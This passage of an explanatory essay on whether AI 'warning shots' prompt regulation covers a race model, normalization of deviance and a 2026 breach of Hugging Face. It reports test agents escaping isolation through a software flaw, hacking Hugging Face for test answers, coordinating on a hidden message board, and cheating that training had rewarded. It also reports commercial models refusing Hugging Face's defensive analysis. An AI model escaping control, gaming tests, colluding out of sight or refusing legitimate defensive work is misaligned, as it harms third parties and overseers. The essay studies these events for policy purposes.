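The advantage of going first is the difference between them, *pV* − *I*. The loss from a catastrophe cancels out because each side bears it whether it leads or follows. The table shows this with a prize of 30, a deployment cost of 10 and an 80 per cent chance that the system is safe.

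| Cost of a catastrophe | Deploying first | Coming second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 | −20 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 24 − 200 − 10 = −186 | −200 | 14 |

Suppose a warning shot convinces both sides that a catastrophe would be ten times worse than they had thought. Going first is still better by 14, so they keep racing, even though each expects to lose by racing. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the damage from a war counts only against attacking, and greater expected damage makes an attack less likely.

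The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy whatever happens. A side that comes second loses 20 only because the other has gone first. If both sides could hold back, each would get zero, which is better than −6, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. The paper contrasts its result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which the two sides choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected loss from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of going first.

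The incentive to go first also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. In this example, neither side would want to go first if the loser were sure of more than about 29 per cent of the prize. The paper therefore proposes treaties that share the gains from AI and a large deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate.

The two sides may also disagree about who is safer. If each puts its own chance of building a safe system at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent, the advantage of going first rises by a tenth of *D*, the cost of a catastrophe, to 24 when *D* is 100 and 114 when *D* is 1,000. A warning shot would then speed up the race, because each side would be more anxious to keep the other from deploying. A side that trusted its rival's safety work more than its own would have good reason to wait.

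Finally, the argument assumes that a warning shot changes beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be, but it might instead change beliefs about how likely one is. An incident in which an AI system escapes its developer's control is mostly evidence about likelihood. If such an incident cut both sides' estimate of *p* from 80 to 30 per cent, the advantage of going first would be 0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1, and each would prefer to wait.

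The model describes what developers do when nobody makes them stop, so it doesn't show that governments would fail to respond to a warning shot. Under the model, a warning shot could work if it led governments to impose liability or share out the prize.

### How incidents become normal

People might also learn from small incidents not to worry. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to pay attention if an AI system ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and the usual response has been indifference. They expect each new attempt to get less attention than the last, until one succeeds.

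In a comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern explains that near misses are easy to dismiss because nothing terrible happens. One person can call a near miss a narrow escape while another takes it as proof that the danger was exaggerated. Gwern also thinks the term "warning shot" is circular, since people use it for whatever happens to convince them. Frump's use of "meaningful" to describe shipwrecks is circular in the same way.

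Even when a disaster kills many people, its cause could be hard to identify. Holly Elmore, who wrote the post and founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time, and each hospital blames something different, such as a power cut or a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest.

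Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Each shuttle that came back safely made the damage seem more acceptable, until the people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues find four causes of this drift in Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and see all four at AI companies:

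- pressure to produce quickly
- treating past success as proof of safety
- safety information that doesn't reach the people who make decisions
- overseers who depend on the companies they oversee

The researchers acknowledge that because they chose three famous disasters, their cases show how the drift happens but not how often it ends badly. The drift isn't inevitable. Nuclear plants have small faults all the time, but their operators have to report many of them, which makes the faults harder to ignore.

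### How warnings could add up

Other people think several events could together lead to regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face breach might not lead to regulation by itself, but that American officials had had several "wake-up moments" within a few months. This fits the research on floods, where policy tends to change as experience accumulates.

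Demonstrations might prompt some of the action that a smaller disaster would, without the harm. One suggestion in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong forum discussion, is to design tests of dangerous abilities and ask politicians or generals to agree beforehand that a given result would call for action. That would make it harder for them to dismiss the result later.

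IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a scale that could serve this purpose. It has five levels of severity for loss of human control over an AI system. At level 3, several signs of trouble may appear at once, but people can still correct the problem. At level 4, they may be losing that ability, perhaps because the system is hiding what it does or working against its safeguards. A government that wanted to act before harm became irreversible would have to commit to acting by level 3, when the evidence would still be open to argument.

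Elmore and the optimists agree more than it seems. She thinks a warning shot is useful only to the extent that people have explained beforehand what it would mean. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in a similar way, but only if people in government were ready to propose one.

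### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it ran them without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. According to OpenAI (2026), the models ran in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, though they could install software through an internal service. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

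Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose AI was behind it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the attacker had reached some internal datasets and credentials but had not tampered with any public models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own test on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they had been leaving one another notes on an improvised message board. They divided up the work, and some followed orders from others. A few refused to take part, one saying that the attack was clearly unethical. Most already had the answer they were looking for, but they kept attacking because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent had found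 it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents crashed the internal service by overloading it. The security team rebuilt the service, accidentally erasing the message board, and testing resumed. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know what the board was. Agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July, and within days they were inside Hugging Face. This closely resembles the drift that Barkett and colleagues describe, especially because information didn't reach the people making decisions.

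Experts disagree about what the breach meant. In Common Dreams, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls it a "quintessential warning shot". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to words such as "rogue", because OpenAI had given the models a hacking task and the tools to do it.

OpenAI's later findings support both of them. When the company repeated the test with the normal ChatGPT set-up, the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI had not monitored the agents' reasoning during these tests, but it estimated that the monitoring system it was using by late August, which it had improved with hindsight, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Better security would probably have prevented the breach, but weak security doesn't explain why the agents attacked a company nobody had told them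 to attack. OpenAI found that a similar kind of cheating had become more common during training, which had rewarded it.

The breach met some of the eight criteria unusually well. OpenAI confirmed that its models had caused it, so there was little doubt about who was responsible. But nobody lost power or water, and few people outside the industry were affected. The backlash was also mixed. Commercial AI models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because the request looked like hacking, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions.

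### What governments and companies did in 2026

The table lists the main actions before and after the breach. The earlier entries come mostly from Kahn and Forlini and from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Action | Credit to the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its unreleased Mythos model can find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software | None |
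| Early June | President Trump orders stronger defences for federal networks and invites developers to submit models for testing before release | None |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause | None |
| June | The US government uses export controls that force Anthropic to withdraw two models for about two weeks | None |
| Until 9 July | OpenAI delays the full release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request | None |
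| After 21 July | OpenAI pauses some training and tightens its security | Most |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Some |
| 30 November | Britain proposes an international compact on AI | Unclear |
| By 4 December | Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI | Possibly some |

The US government acted most forcefully before the breach. Mythos alarmed security officials and bank regulators because of its capabilities rather than any harm it had done, which is good evidence that a demonstration can prompt a government to act without a disaster. But neither Trump's order nor the export controls is a lasting rule like the one on double hulls. The order said that it did not authorise compulsory licensing, and the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards.

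The government also focused mainly on models that companies were about to release. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general release on 9 July, after talks with officials about its safeguards. Within days, agents running on it had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, during an internal test with many of those safeguards turned off. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the attack.

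OpenAI's changes are the clearest result of the breach. The company paused one kind of training on the models it planned to release next, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model were a separate reason for stricter safeguards. The training pause counts somewhat against the idea that competitors never slow down after a warning. But the race model concerns the final decision to deploy human-level AI, when a delay of a few weeks could do a company far more harm.

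The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is harder to attribute to the breach. Its 1,224 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, in case that becomes necessary. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reprints the full text, which doesn't mention the breach. Anthropic linked its support for the letter to research on self-improving AI that it had published in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported Anthropic's earlier appeal seven weeks before anyone outside OpenAI knew who had attacked Hugging Face.

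The letter, which OpenAI helped to word, came out a week after OpenAI's announcement. Staff at rival companies probably needed more than a week to agree on a text and collect so many names, but the breach may still have persuaded some of those staff to sign. One OpenAI signatory wrote that recent events had shown a need for more alignment work. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger said that many people probably felt a general unease with several causes.

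The signatures don't show whether the breach was the main reason people signed. By one count on the first evening, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. If the breach had been the main reason, OpenAI's share might have been the highest. But Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders had signed, and its staff may have been more worried to begin with.

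Mowshowitz became more hopeful because so many senior people signed the letter. Soares was less impressed, and complained that it played down the danger by saying only that a better future "is not guaranteed". The letter's vagueness probably helped it attract signatures, since people could support it without agreeing on how large the risk is or whether to slow down now.

In Congress, Representative Greg Casar responded to the breach by calling for mandatory safety tests and disclosure of security incidents. According to the newsletter Transformer, there were three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by 4 December, and none had become law. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. It is therefore plausible that the breach had some influence on the proposals,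 but concern about Mythos and self-improving AI could have led to much the same ones.

Britain's plan has an even looser connection to the breach. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, including disclosure of incidents and independent checks. He warned mainly about AI that improves itself without human direction. The compact is still a proposal.

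Some state laws have passed, but not because of the breach. California and New York had already adopted their reporting laws, and California's did not require OpenAI to report what had happened. In July, Illinois enacted a law that requires annual outside audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The bill was ready to sign that month, so OpenAI's announcement on July 21 can't have influenced it much.

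Four and a half months is a short time for a legislature. Congress passed OPA 90 seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and at that pace it would pass a law prompted by the breach in December 2027. OpenAI went from the first note on the message board to the attack on Hugging Face in about two months.
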